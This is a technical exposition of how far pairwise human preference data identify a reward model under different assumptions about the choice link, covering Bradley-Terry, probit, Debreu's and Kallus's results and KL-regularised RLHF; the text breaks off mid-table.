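# Identifying reward functions from pairwise comparisons when the choice link is unknown

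## Rewards, pairwise comparisons and the choice link

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows the language model's initial training on text. Annotators compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices, and further training moves the language model toward responses with high scores.

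Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how the difference in reward between two responses affects how often people choose the better one. The standard assumption is that this relationship follows the logistic function, but nobody has established that people's choices do follow it. Econometricians have worked since the 1970s on a version of the same problem, which is how to infer what people value from their choices without knowing the form of the randomness in those choices.

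### The comparison model

Take a prompt $x$, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue, and two responses to it, $y_0$ and $y_1$. An annotator reads both and picks one. A reward function $r(x, y)$ assigns a number to each prompt and response together, and the model of the choice is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = F\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the choice link, the function that turns the reward difference into the probability that the annotator picks $y_1$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) requires $F$ to be increasing and to satisfy $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$. The second condition follows because the choice of which response to label $y_1$ is arbitrary and the two responses' chances of winning must add up to one. It implies that $F(0) = 1/2$, so two responses with equal reward each win half the time.

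The model's substantive assumptions are that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards, and that the same curve applies to every prompt and every pair. A reward gap of 1 between two poems must give the same odds as a gap of 1 between two proofs. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no assignment of rewards could produce them.

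### Random utility, and two links it yields

The usual justification for a choice link is random utility. At the moment of choice the annotator acts on the reward of each response plus some noise, $r(x, y_i) + \varepsilon_i$, and picks whichever total is larger. So the annotator picks $y_1$ when

$$\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1 < r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0),$$

and the chance of that event is the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1$, evaluated at the reward difference. That function is $F$. A choice link is therefore a statement about the distribution of noise. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adds the condition that makes one $F$ enough for all comparisons, which is that the noise must be independent of the prompt and of both responses.

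The noise can represent differences between annotators or inconsistency within a single annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes annotators who make no random errors. Each has a fixed personal bias toward or against each response, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population. Under the other interpretation, the same person would answer differently on different days. If each pair receives a single label from a randomly drawn annotator, both interpretations can lead to identical data.

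The first case is normal noise, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent normal variables with variance 1/2, the difference between any two is standard normal, so $F$ is the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$, known as the probit link.

Suppose instead that each $\varepsilon_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution, whose distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\Delta$ for the reward difference. If $\varepsilon_1$ takes the value $s$, then $y_1$ wins whenever $\varepsilon_0$ falls below $s + \Delta$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(s+\Delta)})$. Averaging over the density of $\varepsilon_1$ and substituting $u = e^{-s}$ gives

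$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(s+\Delta)}\big)\, e^{-s} \exp\!\big(-e^{-s}\big)\, ds = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\, du = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function, written $\sigma(\Delta)$. The comparison model with this link is the Bradley-Terry model.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a psychological explanation for each distribution to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. Suppose a sensation results from many small independent stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution tends to the normal, which gives the probit link. If the sensation is the strongest stimulus, its distribution tends to one of a small family that includes the Gumbel, and the Gumbel gives the logistic link. It is not obvious how either explanation would apply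 to a person weighing two answers to a question.

### The logistic loss

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. With $y^+$ for the winner of each comparison and $y^-$ for the loser, this amounts to minimising

$$\sum \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))\big)\Big)$$

over the dataset. This is the logistic loss. A comparison between two responses with equal fitted reward contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the winner has a lead of 2 in fitted reward the contribution falls to 0.13, and if the winner trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and apart from the complexity of $r$ there is little more to it.

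That complexity does matter, because the data are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which users had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, enough to estimate a separate score for every model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for it. Developers therefore make $r$ a neural network that computes the reward from features of the prompt and response. The estimated reward for one response then depends largely on comparisons among other responses with similar features.

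### Why the logistic form became standard

Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues have collected about two dozen ways to derive the formula. It maximises entropy among models that match each competitor's number of wins, and it makes those win totals a sufficient summary of the results. By one count of arithmetic operations, it is also the simplest formula that behaves sensibly. These are good reasons for a statistician to like the model, but they would hold even if people did not choose the way it describes.

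Luce's choice axiom of 1959 provides a different route because it is a claim about behaviour: the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that critics often call this property too restrictive and that modellers keep using it because it is tractable. Economists had the same motive. Train (2003), in *Logit*, attributes the popularity of the logistic model of choice to its closed-form formula, which is easy to interpret. The probit link has no closed form, which was a real drawback when computation was expensive. Chance also played a part. Cramer (2002), in *The Origins of Logistic Regression*, credits the wide use of the logistic function to "the personal histories and individual actions of a few scholars".

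Sun and colleagues cite some evidence for the logistic curve, but it comes from chess, where work on ratings preferred it to the normal curve partly because it fitted game results better. They also observe that the early papers on RLHF adopted the model without spelling out what it assumes about annotators.

Researchers also had little reason to revisit the choice, because the logistic and probit models usually give very similar fits. For example, suppose A beats B two times in three, and B beats C three times in four. Under the logistic link, the odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. Under the probit link, A should beat C 86.5% of the time. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, it would take several thousand comparisons of A with C to tell these predictions apart.

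### An early departure

The paper that brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning did not use the plain logistic link. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. A clip took the place of a response, and its reward was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. In fitting the reward they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so the link becomes

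$$F(t) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(t).$$

Their reason was that people make errors at some constant rate, which does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward. Under the plain logistic link, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. In random-utility terms, the modified link requires noise that outweighs any reward difference, however large, one time in ten.

The table compares the links. The probit column divides the reward difference by 1.7, which brings the normal curve close to the logistic one in the middle.

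| Reward difference | Logistic | Probit (difference ÷ 1.7) | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% | 94.8% |

The logistic and probit links give nearly the same probabilities for close comparisons but differ when one response is much better. At a difference of 6, the worse response wins about one time in 400 under the logistic link and about one time in 5,000 under the probit. Under the link with random answers, the better response's chance of winning levels off at 95%.

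The modified link also changes training. Under the logistic loss, the penalty for a wrongly predicted choice grows by about one unit for each unit that the fitted reward gap widens. Under the modified link, the penalty never exceeds about 3, so a careless label on a pair with a large fitted gap affects the fitted rewards much less. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure, and adopted the modified link along with several other changes after early experiments suggested that these helped.

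### Identification and rates of convergence

What a dataset can establish about $r$ depends on identification and estimation, which econometricians treat separately. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a feature of a model as identified if the population that generates the data uniquely determines it. If we had unlimited comparisons, and so knew every choice probability exactly, an identified feature would have only one value that fit those probabilities. Estimation means approximating that value from a finite sample. Identification comes first, because no estimation method can converge on a quantity that the population does not determine.

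Suppose the link is logistic and $y_1$ beats $y_0$ with probability 73.1%. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the reward difference must be exactly 1. This identifies the difference but not the levels, because rewards of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do rewards of 5 and 4. In a finite sample of 100 comparisons, a researcher might see $y_1$ win 70 and estimate the difference as $\log(70/30)$, or 0.85. More comparisons would bring the estimate closer to 1, but no number of them could distinguish (1, 0) from (5, 4).

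Likewise, adding a different constant to a reward function for each prompt changes no choice probability. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes an operator who can keep or replace an engine. The reward recovered from preferences is 0.76 too low for both actions at low mileage and 0.10 too high for both at high mileage, so the difference between the two actions is exactly right at both mileages. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and set the level by convention, shifting the predicted rewards to have mean zero.

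For an identified feature, the convergence rate describes how the typical error of an estimate shrinks as the number $n$ of comparisons grows. Under the root-n rate, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 4 times the data. For example, if the true probability of a win is 73.1%, the standard error of the share of wins in a sample is 4.4 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 2.2 with 400. Some of the estimators that avoid assuming a link have only the cube-root rate, $n^{-1/3}$, at which halving the error takes 8 times the data. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times the data at the cube-root rate and 100 times at the root-n rate. A rate leaves out the constant that multiplies it, so a method with a slower rate can still be more accurate in a small sample.

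### When the link is unknown

The example above assumed a logistic link. Under a probit link, the same 73.1% implies a reward difference of 0.62, so even the difference is no longer identified when the link is unknown. The unit of reward is not identified either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

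Even when the link $F$ is unknown, the choice probabilities determine the order of the two responses, provided $F$ is increasing and $F(0) = 1/2$. Under those conditions, $y_1$ has the higher reward if its winning probability is above one half. Kallus argues that choices can be treated as the product of an underlying reward without fixing the link, and that a wrong link can distort both the inferred reward and the language model trained on it. Which other properties of $r$ the choice probabilities determine, such as whether one reward gap is larger than another or the ratio between them, depends on how much one assumes about $F$.

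## What choice probabilities reveal under weaker and weaker assumptions about the link

Many reward functions would still fit even if we knew the exact probability of every choice between two responses to the same prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that don't change the data. Researchers often add assumptions until only one reward function is left, but Skalse and colleagues instead study how much ambiguity remains under given assumptions.

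The table shows what choice probabilities reveal under four assumptions about the link, from strongest to weakest. In every row, data is unlimited and $r$ can take any form.

| Assumption | What the choice probabilities determine | Changes to $r$ that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Known link: $F$ is a known increasing function | Every reward difference within a prompt | Adding a constant for each prompt |
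| Common link: one unknown increasing $F$ governs every comparison | The order of all reward differences, including those for separate prompts | Any change that keeps this order. With a rich set of responses, only multiplying all rewards by one positive number and adding a constant for each prompt |
| Median condition: the higher-reward response wins more than half the time | The order of the responses within each prompt | Any change that keeps this order |
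| No restriction on the noise | Nothing about $r$ | Any change |

### A known link

If $F$ is known and strictly increasing, each probability corresponds to exactly one reward difference, which we find by inverting the link:

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0) = F^{-1}\big(P(y_1 \text{ preferred})\big).$$

For the logistic link, $F^{-1}(p) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a response that wins 88.1% of the time is better by 2.

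*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people compare whole sequences of events in a reinforcement learning task and the link is logistic, their choice probabilities determine each sequence's total reward up to one additive constant. All sequences share this constant because people can compare any sequence with any other. Annotators of language models compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant.

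The number of constants can grow further if the comparisons don't connect all the responses to a prompt. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, nothing connects the rewards of A and B to those of C and D. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point for reward models, where features that responses share can also connect their rewards. A dataset that compares poems only with poems gives no basis for comparing a poem's reward with that of other kinds of text.

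A known link also restricts the choice probabilities in ways that data can contradict. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, but nine reward differences determine all 45 probabilities. In the earlier example, A beat B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beat C at 3 to 1, so the logistic link required A to beat C at 6 to 1. If the true odds were different, no reward function could fit all three probabilities under that link. For some links, a single pair can be enough. The link that Christiano and colleagues used allows for 10% random answers, so no response can win more than 95% of the time, and a pair with a true probability of 97% would rule it out.

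### A common link of unknown form

Now suppose that one increasing link governs every comparison, but nobody knows its form. Inverting it is no longer possible. But a larger reward difference still produces a higher probability, so

$$P(a \text{ over } b) > P(c \text{ over } d) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(a) - r(b) > r(c) - r(d).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are responses to one prompt, and $c$ and $d$ may be responses to another. The idea comes from the psychology of perception, where researchers since Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century have built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) cites that field's adage, "equally often noticed differences are equal", and uses the relation above to define a utility function.

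How much we can learn from the order of the reward differences depends on which responses are available. Take three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 3, and suppose the true link is logistic. The middle response beats the worst 73.1% of the time, the best beats the middle one 88.1% of the time, and the best beats the worst 95.3% of the time. Someone who knows these figures but not the link can tell only how the three responses rank and that the second gap is larger than the first. Rewards of 0, 1 and 100 fit just as well, with a link that equals 73.1% at a difference of 1, 88.1% at 99 and 95.3% at 100. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.01 fit too. If we fix the worst response's reward at 0 and the best's at 1, the middle one's could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

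Four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a much stronger result. Each response beats the one just below it 73.1% of the time. If all pairs share the same link, equal probabilities imply equal gaps, so the rewards must be 0, $k$, $2k$ and $3k$ for some positive $k$, plus a constant. The same argument fixes the relative positions of three equally spaced responses.

Equally spaced responses then provide a scale for locating the rewards of other responses. A fifth response with a true reward of 1.4 would beat the response at 1 less often than the response at 2 would beat it, so it must lie between 1 and 1.5 on this scale. The remaining comparisons among the five responses do not narrow this range, but a scale made of more closely and equally spaced responses would.

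In general, $n$ responses to one prompt give an ordered list of $n(n-1)/2$ differences between only $n$ unknown rewards. Davidson and Marschak point out that finding the rewards that fit then means solving a list of inequalities. The list grows much faster than the number of unknowns, so adding responses usually narrows the range of rewards that fit.

### Why a rich set of responses fixes the reward up to scale

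If the available responses are varied enough, choice probabilities determine the reward function up to scale and additive constants. This is because reward differences are additive, so the difference between responses A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Suppose that two reward functions, $r$ with link $F$ and $r'$ with link $G$, produce exactly the same choice probabilities. Then for every pair,

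$$G\big(r'(a) - r'(b)\big) = F\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

Applying $G^{-1}$ to both sides shows that each reward difference under $r'$ equals $m(t) = G^{-1}(F(t))$, where $t$ is the corresponding difference under $r$. Since $m$ is increasing, it can change the sizes of the differences but not their order.

Now take three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the same prompt, and write $s = r(a) - r(b)$ and $t = r(b) - r(c)$. The difference between $a$ and $c$ is $s + t$ under $r$. Under $r'$ the two smaller differences are $m(s)$ and $m(t)$, and they too must add up to the difference between $a$ and $c$. Therefore

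$$m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, which rules out most ways of relabelling the differences. Cubing them, for example, keeps their order but turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 8, so two steps of 1 still add up to 2, while the step that was 2 is now 8.

Suppose that the differences under $r$ fill the whole interval from $-D$ to $D$, and that the equation holds for all $s$ and $t$ whose sum stays inside it. If we divide $D$ into $n$ equal steps, then $m(D)$ is the sum of $n$ copies of $m(D/n)$, so $m(D/n) = m(D)/n$ and $m(kD/n) = k\,m(D)/n$. Any other difference $t$ lies between two neighbouring multiples of $D/n$. Because $m$ is increasing, $m(t)$ lies between the values of $m$ at those multiples, and both values approach $t\,m(D)/D$ as $n$ grows. Therefore $m(t) = \alpha t$, where $\alpha = m(D)/D$ is a positive constant.

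So every difference under $r'$ is $\alpha$ times the difference under $r$. If we pick one response $y_x$ to each prompt $x$ and set $b(x) = r'(x, y_x) - \alpha\, r(x, y_x)$, then

$$r'(x, y) = \alpha\, r(x, y) + b(x).$$

The same equation explains the small examples. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the positive differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the equation requires only that $m(1) + m(2) = m(3)$, so the ratio of $m(2)$ to $m(1)$ is free. Adding a reward of 2 also requires $m(1) + m(1) = m(2)$, which fixes the ratio at 2.

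Once the reward is fixed up to scale, so is the link. Rescaling the rewards stretches or compresses the link but doesn't change its shape. Unlimited data from sufficiently varied comparisons would therefore show whether the link is logistic.

### Debreu's theorem

The argument above is about whether a second reward function could also fit. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu asked when choice probabilities can come from a common link at all. In economics, a utility is "cardinal" if its differences carry information, not just its ranking of the options.

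*Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states Debreu's theorem in a modern form with two conditions. One is the quadruple condition, which requires that, for any four options $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, $a$ beats $b$ at least as often as $c$ beats $d$ exactly when $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $b$ beats $d$. Choice probabilities generated by any common link must satisfy it, because $r(a) - r(b) \geq r(c) - r(d)$ can be rearranged as $r(a) - r(c) \geq r(b) - r(d)$.

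The other condition, solvability, requires a rich set of options. If $a$ beats $b$ with probability at least $p$ and beats $c$ with probability at most $p$, then $a$ must beat some option with probability exactly $p$. Together the two conditions guarantee a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak, who list Debreu's result along with their own, add that this function is unique up to a linear transformation.

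Their own version relies on what they call stochastic midpoints, which could be used to build the scale in practice. An option $c$ is a midpoint between $a$ and $b$ if $a$ beats $c$ exactly as often as $c$ beats $b$. If the worst option has value 0 and the best has value 1, a midpoint between them has value 1/2, and midpoints of the two halves have values 1/4 and 3/4. Repeating this makes the scale as fine as we like, provided an option exists at each midpoint.

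In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu later reduced this problem and two others to a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. For pairwise choice, each axis shows the utility of one option. One option's utility is constant along each horizontal or vertical line, and pairs with the same choice probability lie along a common diagonal.

The two conditions are sufficient together. According to Ryan, Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee a utility function. Solvability is not necessary. In one of Ryan's examples, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the larger number wins with probability 3/4 plus a quarter of the gap between the two. Solvability fails because no pair has a probability between 50% and 75%, but a common link still exists because the probabilities have the same order as the gaps.

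Ryan also gives an example in which the link stops rising. The better option's chance of winning grows with the gap until it reaches 75% and then stays there. Two options can then each beat a third exactly 75% of the time, even though one of the two beats the other more than half the time, so equal probabilities no longer imply equal gaps. Davidson and Marschak saw the same problem in choices that people never get wrong. Everyone takes 6 cents over 5, and everyone takes a large sum of money over nothing. Both probabilities equal 1, but it would be absurd to conclude that the two differences in value are equal. Their theory assumes that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they avoided comparisons like these in their experiments.

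### Kallus's theorem, and gaps across prompts

Solvability is a strong assumption about the responses to a single prompt, because if a language model can give only finitely many responses, the reward differences among them cannot fill an interval. Kallus shows that a weaker richness condition is enough, because reward differences from separate prompts can be pooled.

He states the requirement for identification first, as an assumption. Consider any candidate reward whose differences put all comparisons in the same order as the true differences. The candidate must then equal the true reward after we multiply all its values by one number and add a constant for each prompt. (He works with the rewards that candidate language models imply, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

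His theorem gives a condition under which the assumption holds. For any difference $u$ within a candidate reward's range, and any sufficiently small difference $v$ such that $u + v$ is also within range, the data must include a prompt with three responses whose candidate rewards fall by $u$ from the first to the second and by $v$ from the second to the third. All three pairs of responses must be possible comparisons. Each triple gives one instance of Cauchy's equation with a small step, and adding up small steps gives the equation for large ones. The triples can come from any number of prompts.

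The number of possible responses to each prompt matters more than the number of comparisons annotators make. A dataset with one pair per prompt can still satisfy the condition if the pair was drawn at random from many possible responses. But if each prompt has only two possible responses, there are no triples whose reward differences must add up. Reversing a pair must still reverse the sign of its difference, but cubing every difference preserves that, so the cubed differences would also fit the data perfectly.

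Kallus mentions that identification is also possible without richness if we fix in advance how the reward differences are distributed across comparisons, and no single value has positive probability. A relabelling that keeps both the order of the differences and their distribution cannot change any of them. It is hard to see how a developer would know this distribution, though.

Pooling works because the common link puts all prompts on one scale. Suppose three poems written for one prompt have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the best beats the worst 88.1% of the time. If one of two proofs written for another prompt beats the other equally often, the gap between the proofs must also be 2, twice the gap between neighbouring poems. This follows without comparing any poem with a proof. We still can't tell whether a given poem has a higher reward than a given proof, because each prompt's rewards include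 their own unknown additive constant.

We can compare reward gaps across the two prompts only if we assume that both have the same link. If each prompt had its own unknown link, we could multiply the rewards of the proofs by 10 and stretch their link by the same factor without changing any choice probability. Each prompt would then have a free scale as well as a free constant. If annotators judge proofs with half as much noise as poems, an analysis that assumes a common link will make the gaps between proofs look twice as large as they should, relative to the gaps between poems.

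A similar caution applies within a prompt. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call a utility function "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to scale and a constant only for a given form of representation. The reward under a common link is of this kind. If $r$ explains the choices through differences, then $v = e^r$ explains them equally well through ratios, because $v(a)/v(b)$ depends only on $r(a) - r(b)$. We cannot tell from the choices whether $r$ or $v$ measures how much people value a response, and we get $r$ only because we asked for a function whose differences match the probabilities.

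Equal probabilities imply equal reward gaps, but no finite number of comparisons can establish that two probabilities are exactly equal. *Recovering utility* (2023) argues that decision theorists put too much weight on proofs of uniqueness, because a utility function can be unique and still be impossible to recover from finite choice data. Further conditions are needed for estimates to approach the true function as the sample grows.

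### When the noise depends on the pair

The common link can fail in ordinary comparisons. Suppose two copies of an essay are identical except that one has a typo. Fixing the typo improves the essay very slightly, but readers who notice it will choose the corrected copy perhaps 99% of the time. If two different essays cover the same subject and one is much better argued, the better essay might win only 60% of the time, because readers differ in their tastes for style, length and tone.

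If both comparisons share the same link, the higher choice probability must come from the larger reward gap, so the typo would have to matter more than the better argument. With the logistic link, the typo produces a reward gap of 4.6, more than ten times the gap of 0.4 from the better argument.

In a random utility model, a common link requires the difference in noise between two options to have the same distribution for every pair. This can fail when some pairs are more alike than others. Two nearly identical texts appeal to the same tastes, so most of their noise cancels and a tiny reward gap decides almost every choice. Much more noise remains when two essays are very different. A related weakness, which Ryan considers a major limitation, is that common-link models cannot accommodate evidence that people rarely choose an option when it is transparently worse than the alternative.

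If the noise is normal but can be correlated between responses, the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\text{standard deviation of the difference in noise}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probit link. Each pair reveals only the ratio. The typo's 99% could come from a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.043, or from a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.3. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal correlations of this kind, however many there are. A more flexible model of the noise would therefore not recover the size of the gaps from the same data.

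### The median condition

Both examples still satisfy a weaker assumption. The corrected copy is better and wins more than half the time, and so does the better essay. The median condition requires only this much of every pair:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(a) > r(b).$$

Each comparison can have its own increasing link, as long as the link equals 1/2 at a reward difference of zero, so responses with equal rewards each win half the time. In random-utility terms, the difference in noise has a median of zero for every pair, but its spread and shape can vary.

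Under this condition, the choice probabilities determine only the order of the responses to each prompt. Suppose a reward function $r'$ ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order as $r$. In each pair, the response with the higher value of $r'$ wins more than half the time, so some increasing link equals 1/2 at zero and the true probability at the gap that $r'$ assigns. Since every pair may have its own link, $r'$ fits all the data.

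The equally spaced responses lose their use as a ruler. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each response still beats the one below it 73.1% of the time, but equal probabilities no longer imply equal gaps, and rewards of 0, 1, 50 and 51 fit just as well. The probabilities of 99% for the typo and 60% for the essay now carry the same information, which is that one response is better than the other. (In a finite sample they still differ, because it takes more comparisons to establish that 60% is above one half.)

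*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same ambiguity from a specific model of annotators. The log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are

$$\beta_{ab}\,\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + \eta_{ab},$$

where the multiplier $\beta_{ab} \geq 0$ represents how much attention the annotator pays to the reward gap, and the default $\eta_{ab}$ is a push toward one response that does not depend on reward. With all defaults set to zero, any reward function that ranks every compared pair correctly can fit the data through a suitable choice of multipliers. For the typo and the essay, gaps of 0.1 and 1 require multipliers of about 46 and 0.41. Gaps of 1 and 0.1 require multipliers of about 4.6 and 4.1.

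Restricting the form of $r$ can recover some of the lost information. For example, if the reward is linear in known features, the winners alone can sometimes identify it up to scale, and the maximum score estimator relies on this. Kallus doubts that the approach extends to much more flexible rewards, because a flexible function can change shape without changing the sign of any difference in reward.

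The median condition can also be wrong, since it requires the majority's choices to form a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally large groups of people assign these values to responses A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each response beats the next one in two-thirds of comparisons, so no reward function can satisfy the median condition, even though every response has an average value of 1.

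### No restriction on the noise

Without the median condition, even the order of two responses is out of reach. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. Everyone chooses the response they prefer, so A wins 60% of the time. But the average advantage of A over B is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4.$$

If the reward of a response is its average value to people, B has the higher reward by 1.4 even though it loses most of its comparisons. If the 60% instead preferred A by 5 and the 40% preferred B by 1, A would still win 60% of the time, but it would have the higher reward by 2.6. A 60% choice probability is therefore compatible with either reward order.

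In random-utility terms, the original example has a reward difference of −1.4 between A and B. The noise adds 2.4 for the people who prefer A and subtracts 3.6 for the people who prefer B. Its mean is zero, but its median is 2.4, so most people prefer A despite its lower reward. A common link would also rule out this noise, because the condition $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$ makes the noise symmetric around zero.

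The example is a failure if the reward is supposed to measure average benefit, because B benefits people more on average and pairwise choices do not record the strengths of preference that would reveal this. If the reward is instead supposed to measure what most people prefer, A is the right choice and can be identified from the data. Defining the reward by majority preference therefore avoids the problem for two responses, but with three responses the majority's preferences may not correspond to any reward, as the three groups above show.

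*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if the defaults $\eta_{ab}$ can take any value for each pair, every reward function fits every set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. We set each default to the part of the log-odds that the reward gap leaves unexplained. For example, if A wins 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41. With a multiplier of 1, a reward gap of −1.4 requires a default of 1.81, and a reward gap of 10 requires a default of −9.59. Both assign the same probability to the observed choices, as does any other reward gap with the matching default, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger neural network can distinguish them. A Bayesian prior could favour one, but that preference would come from the prior and not from the choices.

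## How much of the reward function its users need

If two reward functions fit the choice data equally well and lead to the same final result, it doesn't matter which one a developer ends up with. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Write $f(r)$ for the unlimited data that a reward function $r$ would generate, and $g(r)$ for whatever the developer computes from the reward, such as a trained language model. The data are sufficient for that use if

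$$f(r) = f(r') \quad \text{implies} \quad g(r) = g(r')$$

for every pair of reward functions. Any change to $r$ that leaves the data the same must also leave the result the same.

The table applies this test to five uses. A policy here means the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that a language model assigns to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. The reference policy is the model that training starts from, and a KL budget limits how far training can move from it.

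| Use of the reward | Changes to $r$ that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
| Training with a fixed penalty for leaving the reference policy | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| Training with a separate KL budget for each prompt | Adding a constant for each prompt, and multiplying each prompt's rewards by its own positive number |
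| Training with one KL budget shared across prompts | Adding a constant for each prompt, and multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
| Ranking all policies by average reward | The same as for a shared budget |

### Picking the best response

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Changing the rewards without changing the order of the responses doesn't change which one the user receives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling, because it always picks the response with the highest true reward among the $n$. The median condition is therefore enough, since it identifies the order of responses within each prompt.

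The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter once the ranking contains mistakes. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 3, swapping the two worst reduces the reward obtained by at most 0.1, but swapping the two best can reduce it by 2.9. Both mistakes reduce the share of correctly ranked pairs by the same amount.

### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

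$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Now define the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve this for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, we get $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

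The log-odds of any two responses under this policy are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, a) - r(x, b)}{\beta}.$$

A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out, so only the gaps between rewards matter. Each increase of $\beta$ in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e$.

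Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The table shows the optimal policy for several sets of rewards.

| Rewards | $\beta$ | Worst | Middle | Best | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
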